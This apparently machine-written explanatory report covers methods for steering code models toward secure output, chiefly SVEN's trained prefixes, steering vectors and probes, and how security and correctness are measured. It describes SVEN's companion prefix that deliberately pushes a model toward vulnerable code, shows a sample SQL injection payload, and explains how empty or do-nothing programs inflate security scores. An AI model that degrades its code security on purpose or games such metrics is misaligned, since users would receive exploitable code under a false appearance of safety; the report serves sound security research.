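# Steering code models away from generating vulnerable code

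## What is steering toward secure code, and how is its success measured?

Steering toward secure code is a family of methods for reducing security flaws in the output of code models, which are language models that write or complete programs. These models often produce programs that work but contain well-known kinds of security flaws. Steering changes the numbers a model computes as it generates code, whereas other approaches reword the request, retrain the model or check the finished program. *Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) introduced an early example, SVEN, which pushes a model toward secure code, or deliberately toward insecure code, without changing the model's weights.

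### One task, two programs

Suppose a web application has to look up a user by email address. A developer writes the first lines of the function, and a code model supplies the query. Two completions are likely:

```python
# completion A: string concatenation
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE email = '" + email + "'")

# completion B: parameterised query
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE email = ?", (email,))
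```

Both completions return the same row for an ordinary address. But completion A pastes the visitor's text straight into the database command. If a visitor types `' OR '1'='1` instead of an address, the condition becomes true for every row, and the database returns the whole table. This attack is called SQL injection. Completion B sends the command and the address separately, so the database treats the address as data, whatever characters it contains.

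The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue of software weakness types that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. It has more than 400 numbered entries for software, such as CWE-89 for SQL injection, and MITRE also publishes a list of the 25 most dangerous. Research on secure code generation reports how many CWEs a benchmark covers and which ones a method works on. This report uses "vulnerability class" to mean one CWE entry. Some papers pad the numbers with a zero, so CWE-089 and CWE-89 are the same class. The classes below recur throughout the literature on steering.

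| Class | What goes wrong | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-89, SQL injection | User text becomes part of a database command | Parameterised query |
| CWE-78, OS command injection | User text becomes part of a shell command | Pass the arguments separately from the command |
| CWE-79, cross-site scripting | User text reaches a web page as live markup | Escape the text first |
| CWE-22, path traversal | A file name from the user leads outside the permitted folder | Path function that rejects such names |
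| CWE-94, code injection | The program executes user text as code | Parse the text as plain data |
| CWE-502, unsafe deserialization | The program rebuilds objects from untrusted data | Safe loader |
| CWE-295, improper certificate validation | The program skips the check on a server's identity | Leave the check switched on |
| CWE-125, out-of-bounds read | The program reads memory outside an array | Test the index at both ends |
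| CWE-476, null pointer dereference | The program uses memory without knowing that it received any | Test the pointer first |

A programmer fixes SQL injection by replacing one way of calling the database with another, but fixes an out-of-bounds read by adding a missing line. This difference affects how easily a tool can detect the flaw and what a steering method has to make the model do.

### How a model arrives at one completion or the other

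A code model generates text in tokens, which are short fragments such as a word, a bracket or a quotation mark. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given everything so far, and draws one. The token joins the text and the process repeats. The probability of a whole program is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(\mathbf{x}) = \prod_{t=1}^{|\mathbf{x}|} P(x_t \mid \text{all earlier tokens})$$

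A setting called temperature controls how strongly the model favours the most likely token when sampling. At low temperature it nearly always picks that token, and at high temperature it picks less likely ones more often.

Completions A and B are identical up to `email = `. The next token is either a quotation mark, which leads to concatenation, or a question mark, which leads to the parameterised form. The rest of the line mostly follows from that token, so the security of a program can depend on a handful of tokens, even in a long file. He and Vechev relied on the same observation when they studied real security fixes, where the lines a programmer changed determine whether the program is secure and the unchanged lines are neutral.

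A model may write insecure string concatenation because it learned from developers' code, which contains a good deal of it. Training rewards likely continuations, and insecure ones can be very likely. The prompt matters too. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (De Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) examined tasks on reading files in YAML, a common configuration format. In Python, the prompt imported an unsafe loader, and most programs used it. About one in five samples called `yaml.safe_load` instead, and all of those were secure. In JavaScript, whose YAML loader is safe by default, no working program had the flaw. The models could clearly use the safe call, but the Python prompt made the unsafe one more convenient.

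Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, asked models from the Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama families whether programs were vulnerable. Even with worked examples and a description of the weakness in the prompt, most of the models did about as well as chance, and larger ones were not reliably better. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the numbers a model computes internally, distinguished secure from vulnerable code far more accurately. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (Yan and Yao, 2026), such probes were 71 to 87% accurate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, depending on the vulnerability class.

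A model can "know" the safe form and still write the unsafe one in the sense that its internal state differs between the two, but its output does not reliably follow that difference. In both experiments, however, the probes read the model's state over completed code that already contained the safe or unsafe call. Only an intervention can show whether the same information is active when the model generates the call, and whether it affects which call the model writes.

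### Activations, layers and heads

Steering methods act on particular parts of a transformer, the type of neural network behind code models. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. The list for a token at a given layer is called an activation. Each layer takes a running activation, the residual stream, as input and adds its own result to it. The stream halfway up the stack is the sum of the lower layers' results, and the stream at the top determines the probabilities for the next token.

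Each layer also contains attention heads, which work in parallel to carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. They let a model completing the last line of a function take account of a library imported in the first. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads. Its residual stream holds 4,096 numbers per token, and each head outputs 128.

An activation encodes many things at once, including the programming language, the position in the syntax and the names of variables. To find the part that concerns security, researchers compare the activations for pairs of programs that differ, as far as possible, only in security. Each contrastive pair consists of a secure and a vulnerable program for the same task, like completions A and B.

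He and Vechev took their pairs from security fixes on GitHub, using the function before each fix as the vulnerable program and the function after it as the secure one. They found that existing collections had too many errors to use directly. One dataset had been built by matching keywords in the descriptions of changes, so it listed a change that only renamed a directory as a path traversal fix. Other changes combined a security fix with unrelated cleanup. After manual inspection, 803 pairs remained, in Python and C/C++, covering nine vulnerability classes. An uninspected version of the dataset was about 19 times larger but gave worse results on both security and correctness.

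Yan and Yao had the model write the pairs itself. They sampled ten programs for each task and prompt, labelled them with an automatic security checker, and matched secure programs with vulnerable ones, which gave 9,342 pairs in Python over five classes. In 4,260 of these pairs, both programs came from the same ordinary prompt. In the rest, the vulnerable program came from a second prompt that requested a flaw. The researchers used only the same-prompt pairs to compute the steering signal, so that it would not reflect differences between the prompts.

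Pairs from a model are plentiful, but they are seldom as tidy as A and B. According to the labels in Yan and Yao's dataset, only 6 to 9% of the pairs in each class differ by a single small edit, such as removing the argument `verify=False` that turns off certificate checking. The others restructure the code or rewrite most of it. One pair therefore says little about security. Researchers rely on averaging to cancel the incidental differences, most simply with the difference in means:

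$$\mathbf{v} = \text{mean activation on secure programs} - \text{mean activation on vulnerable programs}$$

The result is a direction in the space of activations. If the averaging has worked, moving an activation along this direction makes it more like those that accompany secure code. If secure programs in the dataset also tend to be longer or use a different library, the direction will include those differences too.

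### Where one can intervene

The steering signal, meaning whatever researchers have learned from the pairs and apply to the model, can enter at several places.

A prefix is a short sequence of trained vectors placed before the prompt inside the model. The model's attention heads attend to it as if it were earlier text, so it influences every later token while the model's own weights stay fixed. SVEN uses such a prefix, about 0.1% of the model's size.

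A steering vector is a fixed direction, often a difference in means, that researchers add to a model's activations while it generates. They can add it to the whole residual stream at one layer or to the outputs of selected heads. A multiplier called the steering strength, usually written α, sets how far the activations move. Its unit varies between papers, so α values from different papers are not directly comparable. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports a test in which a model had to choose between a secure and an insecure option. Adding a security vector around layers 13 to 15 made the model pick the secure option more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Steering toward the insecure option was easier. Because steering changed the model's choice, the test provides evidence that probes alone cannot.

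Features are finer units than whole activations. Researchers obtain them by training a separate network to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, each of which ideally has one recognisable meaning. They can then suppress a feature that accompanies vulnerable code.

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Editing selected weights changes the model permanently and adds no extra step during generation. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) takes this approach.

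All of these require access to the model's internals, which companies do not provide when they sell a model only through an online interface. Steering experiments therefore use open-weight models, mostly small ones, whose parameters anyone can download.

### How often current models write vulnerable code

Such methods would be unnecessary if newer models stopped making these mistakes. De Moura and colleagues tested 32 models from seven developers on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 short programming tasks in five languages covering 31 vulnerability classes. Each task involves a security-relevant operation, but its description doesn't mention security. Each model wrote 100 programs per task, for a total of 380,800 across all models, and the researchers ran a functional test and a simulated attack on every program.

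Among the newest models, the share of programs that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the functional tests on 94% of its attempts, so roughly three in ten of its working programs were open to the attack. OpenAI's share was 30% with GPT-4o in 2024. In every family, the newest flagship wrote more code that was both working and secure than the first did, but it still wrote some working code that was insecure. Vulnerability rates for log injection and HTTP response splitting remained near the maximum in almost every model, although stripping line breaks from the input prevents both.

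The tasks in CWEval are single functions, and results are worse on larger tasks. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review, cites the benchmark BaxBench, in which simulated attacks succeeded against around half of the complete backend applications that worked correctly. Explicitly asking for secure code does not remove the problem. *SecureForge* (2026) found vulnerability rates above 13% in leading models even after giving them the checker's own guidelines.

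### The security rate

The simplest measure of success is the security rate, the share of a model's programs that contain no detected flaw. The vulnerability rate is the share that do contain one. The detector is usually a static analyzer, a tool that searches code for flaws without running it. The most common is GitHub's CodeQL, which runs queries written for particular weaknesses. For completion A, a suitable query would trace the visitor's text from the web request into the database command and report a flaw.

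Details of the count matter. He and Vechev sampled 25 completions per scenario, removed duplicates and programs that did not compile or parse, and computed the secure share of what was left:

$$\text{security rate} = \frac{\text{secure programs}}{\text{distinct programs that compile}}$$

Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* that removing duplicate programs can inflate a model's security rate. If a model writes the same vulnerable program nine times and a secure one once, removing duplicates leaves two programs, one of them secure. The security rate is then 50%, but a developer using the model would get a secure program only one time in ten. Yan and Yao use a different measure, the vulnerability rate, which is the share of generations that CodeQL flags for the one vulnerability class under test.

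A more serious weakness of the measure is that a program can count as secure because it does nothing. Fu and colleagues give an example in which a model with SVEN's secure prefix was asked to ping a web address, a task that invites command injection. The model wrote code that read the address into a variable, followed only by comments describing the command it should run. This is valid Python, so it passes the filter for broken code, and it counts as secure because it never runs a command. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) describes the same effect with simple code unrelated to the task.

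Steering is particularly prone to this error because moving activations too far damages the model's ability to write anything sensible. In one of Yan and Yao's experiments, which used a single vector meant to promote both security and correctness, strengths above 3 led to empty strings, repeated tokens and text that was not code. An analyzer that checks for dangerous calls will find none in an empty string. If the vulnerability rate falls as the strength increases, that alone doesn't show whether the model is writing safer programs or has stopped writing programs.

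### What static analyzers miss

Even a working program that triggers no alarm may be insecure. Analyzers are best at detecting dangerous code that is present in the text. According to *SPLASH* (2026), they are good at catching SQL commands built by string formatting, as in completion A, but a missing check, such as absent input validation, often leaves no pattern for a rule to match. Several of the classes in the table above involve missing checks.

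Analyzers can miss a large share of vulnerabilities. De Moura and colleagues cite a test on code from GitHub Copilot in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples and manual inspection found it in 73.84%. This gap was measured on one benchmark and should not be used to correct results from others. SVEN's evaluation, for instance, left out scenarios that need manual judgment and kept those with an available CodeQL query. This makes the remaining results more dependable but biases the benchmark toward flaws that an analyzer can detect. Analyzers also raise false alarms. He and Vechev found one false negative and one false positive in CodeQL's official queries, and CodeQL's developers confirmed both.

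*Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analyzers, found that they concentrate on familiar classes such as SQL injection, cross-site scripting and buffer overflow. It lists insecure design, misconfiguration and logging weaknesses among the areas that need better coverage. The logging gap matters here because models persistently fail on log injection. Only 11.8% of the surveyed tools claim to have detected at least one exploitable flaw.

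Yan and Yao used CodeQL both to label the programs from which they built their steering vectors and to grade the steered model. A vector built this way could steer the model away from only those vulnerabilities that CodeQL detects, and the model would then score well even if its code still contained others. Nothing in their results shows that this happened, but their evaluation could not have revealed it. They advise reading their figure as a rate of detectable vulnerabilities.

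Researchers have some ways to limit this problem. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* adds a second benchmark that also uses another analyzer, SonarQube, and a manual check of 40 outputs. Instead of using static analysis, CWEval runs each program on an input crafted to trigger the weakness. A failed test is stronger evidence than a suspicious pattern because the program actually misbehaved. However, someone has to write an attack for every task, and a program that withstands one attack may be vulnerable to another.

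### Functional correctness and pass@k

The other half of the evaluation is functional correctness, or whether the code does what the task required. Researchers usually measure it with unit tests, small programs that call the generated code and compare its behaviour with the expected result. He and Vechev, and Yu and colleagues, report their figures on HumanEval, a widely used benchmark of programming problems with unit tests.

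The standard score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k generated programs passes all tests. Researchers generate n programs for a task, count the number c that pass, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over all tasks. The fraction is the probability that k programs drawn from the n all fail. If 3 of 10 programs pass, pass@1 is 30%. For k = 5 the fraction is 21/252, or about 8%, so pass@5 is about 92%. The same model thus looks mediocre or excellent depending on k. For someone who accepts the first suggestion, pass@1 is the relevant number, and a high value of k indicates only whether the model can solve the task at all.

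Yan and Yao evaluated on 274 Python tasks from the security benchmark SecCodePLT (since renamed SeCodePLT). Two of their five vulnerability classes have no unit tests, so they had another language model, GPT-4.1, judge whether each program was correct, with instructions to ignore security. Its verdicts matched a human's on 467 of 500 programs. Where unit tests existed, their pass rates rose and fell with the judge's acceptance rates, but the two rates sometimes differed. For code injection on the unsteered Llama model, the judge accepted 25.5% of programs, while 43.1% passed the tests. Correctness rates based on a judge therefore can't be safely compared with another paper's rates based on unit tests.

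### Measuring both on the same program

SVEN's evaluation measured the security rate on security scenarios without functional tests, and pass@k on HumanEval, whose problems have little to do with security. A steered model could therefore do well on both and still write code that doesn't work in the situations where security matters.

Fu and colleagues built CodeGuard+ to close this gap. It has 91 prompts in Python and C/C++ covering 34 vulnerability classes, each with a unit test. (Some later papers also use the name for the generation technique proposed alongside it; here it means the test set.) Many prompts needed rewriting before the generated code could be tested. One originally called for code to "unsubscribe" an email address, without defining the term, and used a database library that needs a running server. The new version calls for deleting the address and uses a database in a local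 file. The unit test creates such a database, calls the function and checks that the entry is gone. By design, the test checks only function, so code passes whether it builds the query by string concatenation or uses a parameterised query. An analyzer is used to check security separately.

Two further measures use both the unit test result and the security result for each program. Let n be the number of programs, n_p the number that pass the unit test, and s the number that pass it and are secure.

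- Secure-pass@k is the chance that at least one of k programs is both correct and secure. The formula is that of pass@k with s in place of c. For k = 1 it is simply s/n.
- Secure@k_pass considers only programs that already work, and gives the chance that at least one of k of them is secure. For k = 1 it is s/n_p.

If 6 of 10 programs pass the test and 3 of those are secure, pass@1 is 60%, secure-pass@1 is 30% and secure@1_pass is 50%. Secure@1_pass suits a developer who always runs the tests and discards failures. It can make a model that rarely succeeds look better than it is, because the score is 100% if the model's only working program happens to be secure.

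Hardening a model can improve its security scores while slightly reducing the number of usable programs it produces. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) compares a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without a hardening method called DeepGuard, on vulnerability classes outside the training data. DeepGuard raised secure@1_pass from 91.6% to 100% and the security rate from 90.0% to 99.3%. But secure-pass@1 fell from 73.3% to 70.3% because fewer of the programs worked.

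In the rest of this report, the joint rate means the share of outputs that are both secure and functionally correct. This is the same quantity as secure-pass@1, whichever benchmark or detector is used to evaluate the outputs.

### Why the product of two rates is not the joint rate

Some papers report correctness and security for the same set of programs but do not count how many programs are both correct and secure. Yan and Yao summarise their results with the score C(1 − V), where C is the correctness rate and V the vulnerability rate. This score may differ from the actual share of programs that are both correct and secure.

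Their figures for unsafe deserialization on the unsteered Llama model show what the product leaves open. There were 51 tasks with one program each. The judge found 58.8% of the programs correct, which is 30 of 51, and CodeQL flagged 64.7%, leaving 35.3% secure, or 18 of 51. The product of 58.8% and 35.3% is 20.8%. These two totals are compatible with very different sets of programs:

| How the properties overlap | Correct | Secure | Both | Joint rate |
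|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every secure program is also correct | 30 | 18 | 18 | 35.3% |
| Security and correctness are independent | 30 | 18 | 10.6 on average | 20.8% |
| No secure program is correct | 30 | 18 | 0 | 0% |

If a share p of programs is correct and a share q is secure, the share that is both is at most the smaller of p and q, and at least p + q − 1, or zero if that is negative. Here 58.8% and 35.3% sum to less than 100%, so the share that is both could be anywhere from zero to 35.3%. Multiplying the two rates gives the right figure only if correctness and security are statistically independent.

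Correctness and security may not be independent, so the joint rate may differ from the product of the two separate rates. Empty and broken programs tend to count as secure but are never correct, which pushes the joint rate below the product. A model that is good at using a library may get both the function and the safe call right, which pushes the joint rate above it. Telling the judge to ignore security, as Yan and Yao did, keeps the two definitions separate but does not make the properties independent.

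The joint rate becomes less uncertain as the correctness and security rates approach 100%. If 95% of programs are correct and 90% are secure, the joint rate must lie between 85% and 90%, so the product, 85.5%, is off by at most 4.5 points. The uncertainty is greatest for weak or unsteered models. Most experiments use these as the baseline, so the size of a reported improvement is often less certain than the final score. The bounds hold only when both rates describe the same programs, so a security rate from one benchmark and a pass@1 from HumanEval can't be combined to bound the joint rate on either.

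## How does a trained prefix make a code model write safer code?

The most familiar way to influence a language model is to put text in front of the request. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) gives the example that a model is much more likely to write "Obama" when the word before it is "Barack". To get safer code, a developer could similarly open a file with the comment "The following code is secure". He and Vechev tested that comment on CodeGen-2.7B, an open code model from Salesforce with 2.7 billion parameters, and found that it gave no control over security.

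Prefix tuning gives the model a helpful context made of trained numbers instead of words. The model turns each token in a written instruction into a fixed list of numbers, so a search for the best instruction has to jump between these fixed lists. The numbers in a trained prefix can take any value, so gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, can improve them in small steps. Li and Liang developed the method for tasks such as turning tables into sentences. With 0.1% as many trained parameters as ordinary fine-tuning, it did about as well on that task and somewhat worse at summarising news articles.

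### How the prefix enters attention

An attention head computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. To update the current token, the head compares that token's query $q$ with the key $k_i$ of every token so far, and turns the matches into weights that sum to 1. Its output is the weighted average of the values $v_i$:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

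Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. A key determines how much attention a position receives, and a value determines what the position contributes. Normally the model computes both from the text. In prefix tuning, researchers add a few positions before the prompt and train their keys and values directly, in every layer. These positions don't correspond to any words.

The effect on a single head is easy to write down. If λ is the total weight that falls on the prefix positions, then

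$$\text{output} = (1-\lambda)\cdot\text{output without the prefix} + \lambda\cdot\text{weighted average of the prefix values}$$

With λ = 0.1, the head passes on nine tenths of what it would have passed on anyway, plus one tenth of something the researchers trained. The share λ depends on the query, so the same prefix can affect some tokens strongly and others hardly at all. (The equation is exact for given queries and keys. Above the first layer, the prefix has already changed those too.)

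A prefix affects each new token directly, because the model attends to the prefix in every layer, however long the program has become. It also changes how the model represents the prompt, whose keys and values are computed after attending to the prefix, so the steering begins before the model generates anything. But the prefix is the same for every request, whether the user wants a database query or a sorting function. He and Vechev list this as a limitation and suggest making the prefix depend on the prompt.

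The number of trained parameters is the number of prefix positions times the size of the keys and values at one position. For CodeGen-2.7B, He and Vechev used eight positions, which gave roughly 2.5 million trained parameters, or 0.094% of the model's size. Training took about an hour. For the 6.1-billion-parameter version, they used twelve positions, and training took two and a half hours.

Li and Liang found that training the prefix directly was unstable, so they generated it with an auxiliary network that they could discard after training. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Revisiting Prefix-tuning* that this network gives the keys and values a shared structure, so training needs fewer examples. He and Vechev still trained their prefixes directly.

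*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) analyses a prompt as evidence on which a trained model conditions its predictions. According to its theory, some target tasks cannot be achieved with any prompt, only by changing the model's weights. Applied to code, this suggests that a prefix can bring out safe coding practices the model learned in training but may not be able to add ones it never learned.

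### SVEN's training pairs and masks

SVEN trains two prefixes together, one for secure code and one for vulnerable code, in a single run that covers all nine vulnerability classes. A user attaches one and can discard the other. Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev intended the vulnerable prefix for testing how far a model's security can be degraded, though an attacker could also use it.

The 803 training pairs come from three existing collections. CrossVul and Big-Vul build on public vulnerability records, and VUDENC comes from a scan of Python projects on GitHub. While inspecting the data by hand, He and Vechev also rejected some real fixes that would not help in other programs. One added a bounds check that exists only in tcpdump, a program for monitoring network traffic. They used nine tenths of the remaining data for training and the rest for validation.

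The functions average 95 lines, and a fix may change only a few characters. This one comes from a function that returns user-written content as part of a web page:

```python
# before the fix
content = await self.content

# after the fix
content = markupsafe.escape(await self.content)
```

The call to `markupsafe.escape` prevents cross-site scripting, and the rest of the function is the same in both versions. SVEN therefore gives each token a mask value $m_t$, which is 1 if the fix changed the token and 0 if it did not. In the secure version, the mask marks only the changed characters. In the vulnerable version, the same rule would set every mask value to 0, because this fix only adds characters, and the prefixes would learn nothing from it. SVEN avoids this by marking the whole changed line in vulnerable programs.

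### The three loss terms

SVEN combines three losses, which are numbers that training is meant to reduce. Let $c$ be the label of the training program, secure or vulnerable, and let $\neg c$ be the opposite label. $P_c(x_t)$ is the probability of token $x_t$ with the matching prefix attached, $P_{\neg c}(x_t)$ is its probability with the opposite prefix, and $P_0(x_t)$ is its probability under the original model without a prefix. Each probability is conditional on the earlier tokens.

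The language modelling loss makes the changed tokens more likely under the matching prefix:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} = -\sum_t m_t \log P_c(x_t)$$

The contrastive loss makes them more likely under the matching prefix than under the opposite one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CT}} = -\sum_t m_t \log \frac{P_c(x_t)}{P_c(x_t) + P_{\neg c}(x_t)}$$

Take the token that begins `markupsafe.escape` in the secure version, and suppose that it has probability 0.6 under the secure prefix and 0.2 under the vulnerable one. Its contrastive loss is

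$$-\ln\frac{0.6}{0.6+0.2} = -\ln 0.75 \approx 0.288$$

and its language modelling loss is −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.511. If training lowers the probability under the vulnerable prefix to 0.05, the contrastive loss drops to 0.080 and the language modelling loss stays where it was. If the two probabilities are instead 0.06 and 0.02, the contrastive loss is again 0.288, since it depends only on their ratio, even though the model would now rarely write the safe call. The language modelling loss rises to 2.81 in that case, which is why SVEN needs both. For a token from a vulnerable program, the two prefixes swap roles.

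The third loss applies to the unchanged tokens and keeps the steered model close to the original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \sum_t (1-m_t)\,\text{KL}(P_c \,\|\, P_0), \qquad \text{KL}(P_c \,\|\, P_0) = \sum_x P_c(x)\log\frac{P_c(x)}{P_0(x)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero if they are identical. Here, the distributions are over all possible next tokens. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the original model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The loss is 0.028 if a prefix shifts these to 0.7 and 0.3, but 0.583, about twenty times as much, if it shifts them to 0.3 and 0.7.

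The total is a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w_{\text{CT}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CT}} + w_{\text{KL}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

He and Vechev set the contrastive weight to 4 for every model. The example token therefore contributes 0.511 + 4 × 0.288, or about 1.66. They chose a KL weight between 1.6 and 3.2 for each model. At each training step, gradient descent changes only the prefix values.

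None of these terms measures whether a program works. The KL loss preserves the original model's token probabilities on neutral code, in the hope that this also preserves its ability to write correct programs. He and Vechev call this loss an indirect proxy and suggest that future methods could learn from unit test results.

### Results on the trained classes

The test set has 18 scenarios, two for each class, adapted from an earlier evaluation of GitHub Copilot. Each is the beginning of a program with comments describing what should follow. He and Vechev sampled at a temperature of 0.4 and averaged the security rate over ten runs.

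Without a prefix, CodeGen-2.7B had a security rate of 59.1%. The secure prefix raised it to 92.3%, and the vulnerable prefix lowered it to 36.8%. CodeGen models with 350 million and 6.1 billion parameters also started at around 60%. The secure prefix brought them above 85%, and the vulnerable one reduced their rates by 23.5 and 25.3 percentage points.

The next table breaks down the result for CodeGen-2.7B. The security rates are averages over the two scenarios in each class, calculated from the program counts that He and Vechev published.

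| Class | Programs in the dataset | Language | Security rate, no prefix | Security rate, secure prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-89, SQL injection | 408 | Python | 81% | 100% |
| CWE-125, out-of-bounds read | 290 | C/C++ | 81% | 100% |
| CWE-78, OS command injection | 212 | mostly Python | 15% | 97% |
| CWE-476, null pointer dereference | 156 | C/C++ | 15% | 70% |
| CWE-416, use after free | 128 | C/C++ | 96% | 90% |
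| CWE-22, path traversal | 114 | both | 78% | 95% |
| CWE-787, out-of-bounds write | 112 | C/C++ | 67% | 89% |
| CWE-79, cross-site scripting | 100 | mostly Python | 20% | 99% |
| CWE-190, integer overflow | 86 | C/C++ | 79% | 90% |

Nearly three quarters of the overall gain comes from command injection, cross-site scripting and null pointer dereference. In six of the 18 scenarios, over 90% of the original model's programs were already secure, so the prefix had little to improve. More training data did not reliably lead to a larger gain, since cross-site scripting had one of the largest improvements despite having one of the smallest sets of examples.

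The prefix also worked on flaws that consist of a missing check. One scenario asks the program to read an index from the user and return an array element if the index is in bounds. The original model often tested only `i < 3`, which lets negative numbers through, but with the secure prefix it almost always tested both bounds. A null pointer scenario, which calls for allocating memory for a new data structure, was harder. None of the original model's valid programs was secure, but about 48% were with the prefix, so the model was able to write the check. Only a use-after-free scenario got clearly worse, with its security rate falling by 11.3 points.

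Some of these rates are based on very few programs. In one out-of-bounds scenario, about 20 of every 25 completions were duplicates, which left four or five distinct programs per run. Broken syntax doesn't explain the gains, since 3.7% of completions with the secure prefix failed to compile or parse across all scenarios, compared with 4.4% without it. These figures don't show whether the valid programs did what the prompt asked.

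He and Vechev also varied one SQL injection prompt in 16 ways. They introduced misspellings, reworded comments, switched to another database library and, in one version, placed a function that runs commands insecurely before the code to be completed. The original model's security rate fluctuated, but with the secure prefix the rate was 100% every time. The method also improved security on two other models, InCoder (6.7 billion parameters) and SantaCoder (1.3 billion). Those tests left out three of the C/C++ classes because SantaCoder's C code often failed to compile.

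### What the ablations tested

An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to find out how much that part contributes. He and Vechev ran their ablations on CodeGen-2.7B. They varied the weights of the loss terms other than the language modelling loss, but did not remove any term completely.

The chosen settings balance security and correctness. Raising the contrastive weight from 0.25 to 4 improved security without harming correctness, but raising it further made correctness much worse. The KL weight had the opposite effect. Values below 1.6 left the model noticeably worse than the original at writing correct programs, while higher values constrained the prefix so much that it lost some of its control over security.

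*DeepGuard* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains small additions to a model's weights instead of a prefix, but its objective also includes a contrast between secure and vulnerable programs and a KL term. Removing the KL term on Seed-Coder-8B, an open model from ByteDance, raised the security rate from 93.2% to 98.8% but lowered the share of programs passing their unit tests from 86.6% to 74.1%. The joint rate fell from 80.7% to 73.0%. This supports the role He and Vechev gave the term, though in a different method.

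He and Vechev also compared different masks. They trained one version that treated every token as relevant to security, one that marked changed lines, and one that marked changed characters. Treating every token as relevant gave the worst result, and SVEN's combination of character and line masks gave the best.

Training on the uninspected dataset of 15,207 pairs gave worse results than training on the inspected one and took about 19 times as long. Fine-tuning the whole model, with comments in place of the prefixes, failed more severely, as the model didn't respond to the comments and lost its ability to write correct code. That test used a small model from before 2023 and about 1,600 training programs, so it is weak evidence of how well newer models follow a written request for secure code.

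### The reported HumanEval scores

For each value of k, He and Vechev tried four temperatures and reported the best HumanEval score.

| Model | pass@1, no prefix | pass@1, secure prefix | pass@100, no prefix | pass@100, secure prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350M | 6.7% | 6.0% | 18.6% | 19.3% |
| CodeGen-2.7B | 14.0% | 11.7% | 41.6% | 41.0% |
| CodeGen-6.1B | 18.6% | 16.9% | 52.2% | 50.9% |
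| InCoder-6.7B | 15.7% | 16.8% | 46.6% | 46.0% |
| SantaCoder-1.3B | 13.8% | 13.2% | 38.5% | 37.3% |

They describe the losses as slight and acceptable, which fits the scores at k = 100. The drop for CodeGen-2.7B matters more to a developer who takes the first suggestion, because a fall from 14.0% to 11.7% means losing about one in six correct answers. That model also has the best security result. *CoGate* (2026) and *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) both note that later tests on security tasks found that prefix tuning improves security but reduces correctness.

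### What later methods kept

SVEN's training method has lasted better than its prefix. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) introduced SafeCoder, which builds security into instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. SafeCoder still learns from pairs of secure and vulnerable programs and applies the security losses only to the tokens that differ. But it updates the model's weights instead of training a prefix, and it replaces SVEN's manual inspection with an automated search that uses CodeQL to verify fixes.

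SafeCoder has only one model, so it cannot use SVEN's contrastive loss, which compares two prefixes. To discourage insecure tokens, it instead applies an unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − P), to each marked token of a vulnerable program, where P is the token's probability. The loss rises from 0.22 when P is 0.2 to 2.30 when P is 0.9. On six models and 60 test scenarios, security rates reached about 90%, roughly 30 points higher than with instruction tuning alone.

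Other methods have adopted the same focus on differing tokens. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* describes Localized Preference Optimization, which trains a model to prefer secure programs and focuses the training signal on the places where they differ from the vulnerable versions. Revised versions of SVEN's security scenarios also remain a common test for new methods.

### Prefix tuning on other and newer models

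The broadest comparison covers older models. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, applied seven lightweight training methods to eight models with 1 to 16 billion parameters, including CodeLlama and several versions of CodeGen. They excluded Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder for practical reasons. Each model wrote 486 Python programs with each method, on tasks from 13 vulnerability classes. They measured the share of all programs that compiled and triggered no alarm. This measure did not include functional tests.

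Ordinary prefix tuning raised this share by 11.1 percentage points on average, compared with 9.5 for SVEN, and did better than SVEN on six of the eight models. The comparison is a poor test of whether SVEN's contrastive and KL losses help, because the contrast depends on vulnerable counterparts to secure programs, and the training set that Lee and colleagues describe consists of about 140,000 secure programs. Prompt tuning, a simpler method, did best on seven of the eight models, with an average gain of 13.6 points. It trains vectors only at the model's input, and the model computes the keys and values in the higher layers from them.

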